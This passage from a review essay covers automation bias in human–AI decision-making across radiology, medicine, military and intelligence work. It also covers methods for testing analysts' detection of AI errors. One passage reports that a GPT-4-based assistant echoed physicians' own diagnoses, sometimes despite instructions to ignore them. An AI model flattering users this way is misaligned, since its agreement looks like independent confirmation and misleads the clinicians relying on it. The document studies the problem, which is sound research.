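The difference in task probably explains why fourth-year residents resisted wrong advice better than radiologists with 15 years of practice. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues used written reports, not images, so someone had already found and described the abnormality. A resident who knew the guidelines could work out the next step from the text and see that the AI's estimate didn't fit. Choosing a BI-RADS category from an image involves more judgement, so a suggestion can more easily change the decision. Experience seems to protect best when it gives the analyst firm grounds for disagreeing. The study of residents can't show whether the breast rotation or the extra years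 made the difference, because all the senior residents had both.

### Students and qualified radiographers

Radiographers take X-rays and, in some countries, also interpret them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching, and trust*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, mostly in the UK and Ireland. Each participant judged up to three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then the AI's diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

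| | Students, before → after AI | Radiographers, before → after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 44.3% → 57.3% | 50.5% → 65.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 59.0% → 49.4% | 68.6% → 64.3% |

Wrong AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and radiographers' by 4.3, while correct feedback helped both groups about equally. The evidence that experience reduces the harm from wrong feedback is thin, however. Only nine examinations had wrong AI diagnoses, participants made fewer than 100 final decisions about them, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly in any condition. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on a phone. There is stronger evidence that students changed their minds more often than radiographers. Students reported doing so after 32.7 per cent of the AI's diagnoses, compared with 19.3 per cent for radiographers.

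Studies with planted errors may make novices look more suggestible than they are at work. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial system's ordinary output. Ten residents in Romania, with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging, rated 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they saw the AI's findings beside their original ratings, which they could revise. They changed only 9.7 per cent of the ratings. Of the changed ratings, 60.6 per cent moved closer to the experts' rating and 37.0 per cent moved further away.

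The residents' confidence changed more than their accuracy. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57, while exact agreement with the experts rose from 46.6 to 47.6 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In most cases where only confidence changed, residents said they had trusted the AI over their first judgement. Some of the rise in confidence may have come from looking at the images a second time, since no comparison group did this without AI. Still, a supervisor who takes a resident's growing confidence as a sign of growing skill could be mistaken.

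### When experts ignore good advice

Field experience could also make people too reluctant to accept AI advice. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite research in which both novices and experts rejected good algorithmic advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Novices rejected it because they couldn't understand it, and experts because they felt strongly accountable for their own decisions. In the trial of 50 physicians, those given GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone, so they evidently left much good advice unused.

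In a well-known military case with far worse consequences, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. One case can't show how often trained people do this, or whether less experienced sailors would have done better.

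The radiography results don't suggest that experience makes the problem worse. In cases where the AI was right, radiographers' initial error rate was 49.5 per cent, and the AI's help lowered it by 14.7 percentage points. Students' error rate started at 55.7 per cent and fell by 13.0 points. Both groups therefore missed most of the possible benefit, which is understandable given how often the AI was wrong.

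Experts may also accept advice they don't believe. Two of the radiologists in Munich said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. More experience in reading scans wouldn't remove the legal concern.

### Experience with AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) examines how familiarity with AI itself affects reliance. The study surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, who were not chosen for military experience. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The task was new to nearly everyone, so differences in field experience should matter little.

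Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to overestimate both the AI and their own understanding of it, and people who know a lot to recognise its limits. The results broadly matched these expectations. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to AI advice, those with a little more showed automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most.

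The survey can't show whether a short introduction to AI could do harm by moving people from distrust into overconfidence, because it compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone as they learned. People who know more about AI may also differ in education, age or interest in technology. Only randomised tests of courses could separate the effect of learning about AI from the effects of these differences.

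A high score on Horowitz and Kahn's scale also mostly indicates exposure to AI, not expertise in it. The scale combined experience of using AI or writing code, familiarity from news and conversation, and two factual questions. Knowledge counted for just a fifth of the score, and only 25 of the 9,000 people answered the questions correctly. None of these people would have known the error record of the particular system advising them, which is what an analyst needs most.

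### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and released the results in spring 2026. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Where they came from | One US academy | Nine countries |
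| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Science or engineering education | 59% | 36% |
| Correct in practice, before any advice | 77% | 52% |
| AI background, from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Reported as rejecting right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues estimate that, when the advice was wrong, cadets switched to it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. These estimates cover the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the answer, and are adjusted for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores.

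Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* attributes this to training. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but it also selects them, and those in the study volunteered. The groups differed in other ways too, as the rest of the table shows. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who can hardly do a task have good reason to take advice, so some of what looks like automation bias in the public may have been sensible. The cadets also took part three years after the public, when ChatGPT had made AI's mistakes widely known.

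Statistical adjustment can't remove differences that nobody measured, such as motivation, and five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability. AI background didn't predict who followed wrong advice once the other factors were in the analysis, which counts against the idea that the cadets' knowledge of AI protected them, though a simple adjustment could miss a curved relationship like the one in the earlier survey. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that training made the difference, but they lean towards that explanation in their conclusion. Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would remove some of the selection bias, and randomly assigning cadets to an extra course would remove nearly all of it.

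Most of the rejections of right advice that Kahn and colleagues count were probably cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had it. The percentages are based on 516 rounds, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The advice should have been right in about 258 of these, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections. If all of those were real, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in almost nine out of ten of the rounds with right advice, although they got 77 per cent right in practice. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that cadets ignore right advice as often as the public does.

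The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) as when it was described as still being tested (4.6 per cent). The comparison group changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases. Paying attention to how well a system has been tested is a good habit, but it couldn't improve the cadets' scores here because the advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the description.

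Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the US military. The cadets also had little field experience, so the result can't show how a veteran air-defence officer would use the same advice.

### AI support in military analysis

Intelligence analysts usually assemble an account from many sources rather than give one answer. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested this kind of work with 29 German soldiers studying for a master's degree in intelligence and security. The soldiers had 30 minutes to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria, using 50 news articles. Fourteen had an AI tool that used the articles to answer questions, summarised them and labelled names and places. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search.

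The soldiers with AI averaged 18.2 points and those without it 11.5. The soldiers with AI also came closer to experienced analysts in estimating how likely various claims were to be true. Their advantage was clearest on short factual questions, such as how many people had been hurt, but they showed no significant gain on questions that needed an argument from conflicting evidence. They made better judgements than the soldiers without AI but were no more confident in them.

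Two of the questions had a false premise. One asked which other nations had taken part in an American air strike, when none had. The AI's search function answered both wrongly because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. Nitzl and colleagues don't report how many soldiers accepted these answers, so the experiment shows that the tool helped overall but not whether the soldiers could tell when it was wrong.

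Seven military intelligence experts also took part, but only to set the standard for marking. They worked without AI or a time limit and took almost four hours on average. Nitzl and colleagues assume that experienced analysts would see even more value in the tool than the students did. The Munich study suggests the opposite, since residents gained the most from AI and neuroradiologists had little room to improve. Researchers could test this by giving experts and students the same tool, the same half-hour limit and more questions with false premises, then recording which of the AI's answers each person accepted.

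## Working routines and prompts compared with training

Training changes what analysts know before they see a case. An employer can also change what happens while they are deciding. One way is a working routine, such as having analysts record their own judgement before they open the AI's advice. Another is a prompt, which here means a message or signal beside the advice. These aids don't rely on analysts remembering a lesson, but the benefit may disappear when the aids are removed.

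*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this approach to AI advice. It borrowed the idea from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. The paper cites studies in which they improved doctors' diagnostic accuracy more than teaching about common reasoning errors did. Those studies concerned diagnosis in general, so they don't settle which works better for AI advice.

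### Judging before seeing the advice

In their own experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly for three-quarters of the meals. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

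| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on those meals from about 72 to 67 per cent, which nearly cancelled the larger gain on the meals where the AI was wrong. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than simply waiting.

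Participants also found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a 5-point scale, against 2.64), and those who liked or trusted a system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues see a trade-off between how well a design works and how acceptable people find it. Part of the link between lower ratings and better performance may have another cause, because people who distrust an AI will reject more of its wrong advice whatever the design. On average, participants rated the forcing designs only slightly lower for trust and for wanting to use the system often, and both differences could be due to chance.

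Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the answer-first routine on its own. The participants were 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, and the main analysis included 218 of them. They read descriptions of 12 classroom situations and, for each, chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. An answer counted as correct only if both matched an expert panel's choices. One group recorded an answer before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. The recommendations were right for six situations and misleading for the other six, and participants were never told which were which.

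| | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, judging before seeing it nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer (odds ratio 1.91, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). Participants who judged first did about as well as the group without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse. When the advice was good, the order made no significant difference (odds ratio 0.82, interval 0.60 to 1.13), though the interval includes losses large enough to matter.

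If a complete match with the advice counts as accepting it, d' is about 1.04 for people who judged first and 0.50 for those who saw the advice first. General instructions to be sceptical left d', calculated in a similar way, almost unchanged. Judging first therefore seems to do more than make people sceptical, although both calculations include answers that people would have given without the advice.

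Whether the routine improves overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Yan's results, judging first raised accuracy by 16.2 percentage points when the advice was misleading and lowered it by 1.0 when the advice was good. At those rates, the routine helps only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in 17. If the true loss with good advice were 5 points, the AI would have to be wrong in nearly one case in four.

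Quite a few participants in the group that judged first must have changed their answers against the advice, perhaps because answering again made them reread the situation. In that group, good advice turned 19.5 per cent of answers from wrong to right, and misleading advice turned 10.3 per cent from right to wrong. If nobody had changed an answer against the advice, the first answers would have been right 46 per cent of the time before good advice and 64 per cent before misleading advice. Those two rates should have been about equal, since participants hadn't yet seen any advice.

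In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors diagnosed ear disease from images before seeing an AI's answer. They then abandoned 46 correct diagnoses, including 33 that the AI had agreed with. But they also corrected 384 mistakes, and when their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted the AI's 79 per cent of the time. Judging first evidently didn't make them stubborn, although the study had no group that saw the advice first.

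Other evidence from experts is mixed. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, found that people relied less on wrong advice when they made their own judgement before seeing the AI's. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises research in which radiologists who judged first made less use of AI advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. An experienced radiologist may find a firm first impression harder to abandon than a student teacher would.

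### When the AI sees the analyst's answer

With a conversational system, the order of work can affect the AI's advice as well as the analyst's judgement. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. For 27 physicians, the AI gave its analysis first. The other 43 first wrote their own answers using conventional resources, then pasted those answers into the system with the case. In both groups, the AI could then list where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

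Physicians averaged 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when they went first. Those who went first had averaged 75 per cent before they saw any AI output. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (interval 1.1 to 16).

The AI was much better in this trial than in Yan's, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. It scored close to 90 per cent by itself, and the researchers planted no errors. A routine that protects against wrong advice helps little when most of the advice is good. Even so, consulting the AI as a second opinion lowered the score for the diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases, while raising it in 52.

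When physicians went first, the AI tended to repeat what they had written. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases where it had seen them, and in 3 per cent where it had gone first. This influence sometimes persisted even when the AI was instructed to disregard the physician's answers. A physician could easily mistake such agreement for independent confirmation. According to *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a physician's correct first impression may improve the AI's advice, and a wrong one may make it worse.

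Software can keep an analyst's answer from influencing the AI by storing it where the AI can't see it until both have finished. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests this safeguard but didn't test it. The same article cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. Analysts may therefore also benefit from recording their judgement before hearing a colleague's advice.

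The trial also suggests that better software can provide some of the benefit of a training course. Its participants had only a brief demonstration, yet their scores rose by 7 to 10 points with the AI. In the earlier trial of 50 physicians, which used the same cases and scoring, ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve scores. Everett and colleagues credit the new design. But 32 per cent of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent in the later trial, so experience may explain some of the improvement.

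### Signals about the particular case

A routine makes analysts think but gives them no new information about the case. The third Lahore trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, tested a prompt that did provide new information. All 72 physicians had already been trained to use language models, and the trial's registration required at least ten hours of this training. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each one. The researchers had put a serious error into three of the six recommendations.

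Half of the physicians saw only the recommendation. For the others, the software added two things when they opened it:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard sets of medical questions, as a reminder that it makes mistakes
- a traffic light and a numerical rating, based on how confident three language models were in that particular recommendation

The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which also gave the advice. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100 per cent, and green only if all three were completely confident.

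Physicians who saw the prompt scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the prompt helped only on the three cases with errors, it raised scores by about 15 points on each of them.

The trial can't show which part of the prompt helped, because no group saw only the accuracy figure or only the light. The accuracy figure is the same for every case, so by itself it could mainly make physicians more or less willing to accept advice, while the light can show them which advice to doubt. The invented analyst from the earlier worked example disagreed with an AI in 30 cases out of 100. Suppose a light turned red for 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations in those cases and 3 of the 20 right ones. If the analyst followed the AI except when the light was red, the score would rise from 79 to 85, and d' would rise from 0.32 to 1.88. Without the light, the score would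 return to 79, because the analyst would have learned nothing.

The 7.6-point gain is therefore not evidence that physicians reasoned more carefully. Some may have done so after seeing a red light, but others may have simply obeyed it. Researchers could separate these effects by giving another group a light that changes colour at random. If that group also did better, the light would be working partly by making physicians pay attention.

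The light may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers planted the errors, so the three models were judging mistakes they probably wouldn't have made themselves. When a language model makes its own mistake, others trained on similar material may make the same one and be just as confident about it.

Signals can also discourage people from checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, half of them wrong. Some participants saw how uncertain the model was about its whole answer, some about each step of its reasoning, and some about each word. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. Showing uncertainty for each step led them to do fewer web searches and open fewer sources. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. A physician who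 sees a green light may likewise decide not to recheck the test results.

### Adapting support to the analyst's trust

Giving everyone the same prompt will reach some people who trust the AI too little and others who trust it too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to give each person the correction they needed at that moment. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients, each with advice from a simulated AI. In each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw the advice, answered again and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

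Trust strongly affected whether doctors accepted a diagnosis. They accepted 26 per cent of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

The researchers then adapted the advice to the last trust rating. The AI explained why its answer might be right if the rating was 4 or below, and why it might be wrong if the rating was 9 or 10. Each kind of explanation reduced the error it targeted, among both doctors and laypeople. Showing supporting explanations every time was less useful and made doctors less accurate. In a further test, 60 laypeople answered science questions with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. The results below cover questions where the person and the model initially disagreed.

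| | Ordinary advice | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final answers when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The comparison isn't fully randomised, because earlier explanations could affect who later reported low or high trust. In the experiments with the simulated AI, participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering whenever they got an explanation, so some of the benefit may have come from the delay. A 10-second pause without an explanation reduced over-reliance among laypeople with high trust, but telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking" for 10 seconds didn't help.

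The method would be hard to use at work, where few analysts would rate their trust after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from people's earlier decisions and the AI's record, but the best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with reported trust. None of the five detected very low or very high trust well. High trust is also appropriate when the AI is reliable, so a fixed cut-off could make analysts doubt an excellent system. The researchers suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual reliability instead.

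### After the prompt is gone

An employer choosing between a prompt and a course needs to know how well staff will perform if the prompt is no longer there, for instance because a hospital changes supplier. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes the general point that a system that improves people's performance while they use it can help, harm or not affect what they can do later without it.

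Yan tested participants again about two weeks later, on six new situations without AI. Those who had judged first got 47.2 per cent right, compared with 40.8 per cent for those who had seen the advice first and 45.2 per cent for those who had never had AI. The gap between the first two groups could be due to chance (interval for the difference −1.7 to 14.4 points). A clear gap would have shown only better unaided judgement, not that the routine had become a habit. To test for a habit, Yan would have had to give participants advice again and let them choose when to look at it.

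The third Lahore trial and the trial by Everett and colleagues each ran for a single session with the aid in place, so they can't show whether it left a lasting benefit. That probably depends on the kind of aid, because an analyst can keep judging cases before seeing the AI's advice without any special software, but can't reproduce a traffic light that depends on three other models.

Routines could also supply material for training. If software stores the analyst's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer, a trainer can calculate the two reliance rates once the correct answers are known. The trainer can also show analysts which good advice they rejected and which bad advice they accepted.

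Researchers comparing prompts with training would need to assign analysts at random to four groups and test them with the prompt and again without it. All the physicians in the Lahore trial had already been trained, so the trial shows what a prompt adds to training but not whether a prompt could replace training. The scores below are invented to show why both tests matter.

| | Neither | Training only | Prompt only | Both |
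|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice, with the prompt for those assigned to it | 70 | 76 | 78 | 80 |
| AI advice, no prompt for anyone | 70 | 76 | 70 | 72 |

On the first test, people did better with the prompt than with training, and best with both. The second test, taken without the prompt, shows that the prompt taught them nothing. People who had both kept only 2 of the 6 points that training gave on its own, perhaps because they had followed the light instead of practising what they had learned. If they had scored 76 or more on the second test, an employer could safely combine the two. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) argues that competence, reliance and bias can change separately, so the second test should include right and wrong advice as well as some cases without AI.

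If researchers are testing a prompt to judge first, they can't ask the comparison groups for a first answer, because that would give those groups the same routine. They could instead randomly vary which cases come with wrong advice, as Yan did, and compare the groups' final answers. Sample size is a bigger obstacle. To measure the difference in a prompt's effect between trained and untrained analysts as precisely as the third Lahore trial measured its prompt's effect, researchers would need nearly 290 physicians, four times as many as that trial had.

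A hospital that already uses a prompt could test whether it still helps by switching it off for a random tenth of cases. If radiologists handle the AI's advice equally well without it, either they no longer need the prompt or it never helped them. Comparing results from the first and sixth months can help to show which.

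## Testing proficiency and retention

A hospital can test a prompt by switching it off, but radiologists can't unlearn their training, so the hospital has to compare those who took a course with those who didn't to find out whether it worked. To judge whether a particular radiologist is ready to work with an AI, it needs enough cases to distinguish skill from luck. Both tests require cases with known correct answers.

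### The parts of a sound test

Suppose a radiology department wants to know whether a one-day course improves how its 40 radiologists use an AI. It could randomly choose half of them to take the course now and have the rest take it in six months. It could then test everyone before the first course, just after it, and again before the second course. The radiologists who are waiting serve as an untrained control group, and everyone eventually takes the course.

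Each test should mix cases without AI, cases with correct advice and cases with wrong advice. The cases without AI provide a baseline, so that the evaluator doesn't mistake better reading of scans for better use of the AI. The cases with correct advice show whether the course has made people more suspicious in general. The evaluator also needs several sets of cases and should randomly assign which set each person gets in each test. Otherwise, differences in difficulty between the sets can look like effects of training, as they did in the study of intelligence analysts and AI-generated images.

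The invented results below show what the control group adds.

| | Before | Just after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained: resisted wrong advice | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| Untrained: resisted wrong advice | 40% | 52% | 50% |
| Trained: accepted right advice | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| Untrained: accepted right advice | 80% | 80% | 81% |

Just after the course, the trained radiologists' resistance to wrong advice is up 30 points. The untrained ones gain 12 points from taking the test, perhaps because they learned from it that the AI can be wrong, so the course accounts for 18 points. Six months later, the trained group's gain is 20 points, of which the course accounts for 10, a little over half its initial effect. Without a control group, an evaluator would have concluded that two-thirds of the benefit had lasted.

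All the test cases should be new to the radiologists, but only some should resemble those in the course. If the course taught that the AI mistakes surgical scars for tumours, new images with scars test whether the radiologists learned that lesson, and images where the AI makes other kinds of error test whether they learned to catch its mistakes more generally.

The order of cases can also affect test results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI coding agent that wrote and ran programs by itself. The agent's code sometimes failed automatic checks and sometimes contained silent defects that passed them. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 that came after a single correct task. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a test that opens with an obvious error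 will overstate how well people catch silent defects. Participants were also often very confident while missing silent defects, and some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem. An evaluator should therefore record what people checked, and not rely on how confident they felt or how much checking they did.

The last part of the test uses an AI whose weak spots have changed, as can happen after a software update. The evaluator can tell the radiologists the right answer after each case and count how many cases they take to adjust. A radiologist who adjusts quickly has learned to keep track of an AI's record, while one who keeps overruling the new version on scars has learned only where the old one failed.

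### Scoring when the truth is disputed or unknown

Mammograms are among the easier cases to score. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, collected 50 mammograms from women with biopsy-confirmed cancer and 50 from women who showed no sign of it for at least two more years. Some of the positive images dated from a year or two before the diagnosis, when the original reader had called them normal although the tumour was visible in hindsight. Such images make good test cases because a professional has already missed the cancers in them. But scoring by biopsy and follow-up is slow, and it counts a woman as healthy if her cancer takes longer than two years to appear.

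A biopsy can't settle other questions, such as how suspicious a region looks or which of two treatment plans is better. For these, evaluators usually ask a panel of experts, as Yan did for the teaching plans. Panelists should answer separately before they discuss a case, and without seeing the AI's advice. If they see it, they may adopt some of its errors, and analysts who accept the same wrong advice will be marked correct.

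A panel's mistakes also limit how well a score measures an analyst's accuracy. If a panel is right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no cases, a perfect analyst will agree with it only 90 per cent of the time. An analyst who is also right on 90 per cent, but whose errors are independent of the panel's, will agree with it on about 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Evaluators can reduce the problem by setting aside cases on which the panel splits. Those cases can still be useful, because the best answer to some of them may be that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

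Intelligence officers can sometimes test their judgement by waiting to see whether the events they forecast happen. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes four forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a Russian missile test by a given date, and the researchers calculated Brier scores once the outcome was known. This method works for questions with a deadline and a clear outcome, but it needs many forecasts. Events that an analyst rates at 70 per cent should fail to happen three times in ten, so one surprise doesn't prove the analyst wrong.

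Most intelligence reports don't contain a list of dated forecasts, so agencies grade the reasoning as well. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, sets the criteria in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Its nine tradecraft standards require an analyst to:

- describe the quality of the sources
- express uncertainty properly
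- separate evidence from assumptions and judgements
- analyse alternatives
- address what matters to the reader
- argue clearly and logically
- explain any change from earlier judgements
- make accurate judgements
- use visual information where it helps

Agencies must review their reports against these standards and train analysts in them every year. The latest revision listed in ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* is from June 2023.

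The 2015 text also assigns probability ranges to words. "Likely", for example, means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. An evaluator could therefore collect every judgement that an office called likely and check whether 55 to 80 per cent of them came true. That would test calibration without having to grade any single report.

Grading the reasoning itself is less dependable. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people grade 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems, using a scoring guide based on the directive. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, reliability was 0.37 for a single grader, which counts as poor, 0.61 for the average of three graders and 0.77 for the average of six. Dropping the standard on visual information helped almost as much as going from three graders to six. The graders were humanities postgraduates with two hours' training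 in the guide, so experienced reviewers might agree more, but real reports are harder to grade than self-contained exercises.

Agreement between graders doesn't make a grade valid, either. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* points out that the directive also assumes that its standards capture good reasoning and that good reasoning produces more accurate judgements. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that influential insiders shaped such norms without testing them, and that some current practices could make analysis worse. In the scoring guide from the study by Marcoci and colleagues, for example, the grades for accuracy run from "unclear" through "conditioned" to "unconditioned", so a report can apparently earn full marks for a plain, firm judgement that later proves false.

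When an AI has drafted part of a report, an analyst who passes on a false claim might still get a good grade, because language models write fluently and can list sources, caveats and alternatives on request. Evaluators can test for this by planting a specific error in the draft, such as a misquoted source or an omitted report, and checking whether it remains in the analyst's version. They can tell whether the analyst caught the error without knowing the answer to the larger question the report addresses.

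### How many errors a test needs

If a department let analysts work with an AI only after they caught all three errors in a test, it would pass, on average, about 34 per cent of those who catch 70 per cent of the AI's errors (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). It would also fail more than a quarter of those who catch 90 per cent. A longer test separates the two groups much better.

| Share of errors the analyst really catches | Chance of catching 3 out of 3 | Chance of catching at least 16 out of 20 |
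|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 34% | 24% |
| 90% | 73% | 96% |

Even a test with 20 errors measures one analyst's detection rate only roughly. An analyst who catches 14 of the 20 scores 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 48 to 86 per cent. Catching 56 out of 80 gives the same score and narrows the interval to about 59 to 79 per cent. A perfect score is also uncertain, since an analyst whose true rate is 86 per cent has a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 20.

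Evaluating a course requires fewer wrong AI recommendations per analyst than assessing each analyst does, because the evaluator can pool responses across the group. If 50 analysts each see six wrong recommendations, the evaluator has 300 responses from which to estimate the group's average. Responses from the same person or to the same case tend to be alike, so the estimate is somewhat less precise than it would be with 300 independent responses. Six responses per analyst could be enough to evaluate the course fairly but too few to decide which analysts need more practice.

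For years, airports have tested individual security officers with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the machine added it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at one European airport over four years.

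They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between officers and not chance. It grows with the length of the test:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Here k is the length of the new test divided by the length of the old one. On average, an officer had to see 125 artificial threats for the test to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. By the same formula, a test with 20 threats would have a reliability of only about 0.27 at this airport, so chance would account for nearly three-quarters of the variation in scores.

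Analysts who work with AI may differ from one another more than these officers did, in which case a shorter test would be enough. Easy tests need to be longer. As the officers' average hit rate rose over the four years, their scores bunched near the top, and the number of threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled from 93 to 189. If nearly all analysts catch the seeded errors, the evaluator should try harder ones before concluding that the analysts are equally good.

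### Why frequent seeded errors can overstate vigilance

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who detected more of the projected threats also did better on these tests, so performance on them does reflect real detection skill. But officers found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected threats. Buser and colleagues suggest that projected threats are easier to detect because some look unrealistic. Officers at another airport had judged about a third of such images to look artificial. AI errors that a trainer has made up may similarly look odd in ways that the AI's own errors don't.

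Seeded threats can also overstate how well people detect threats, because they are common. The airport data can't show this effect, since covert tests and projected images occur in the same stream of bags, but the mammogram data can. Evans and colleagues inserted their 100 images into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1 per cent of the women had cancer. Six of these radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer.

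| | Normal work (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
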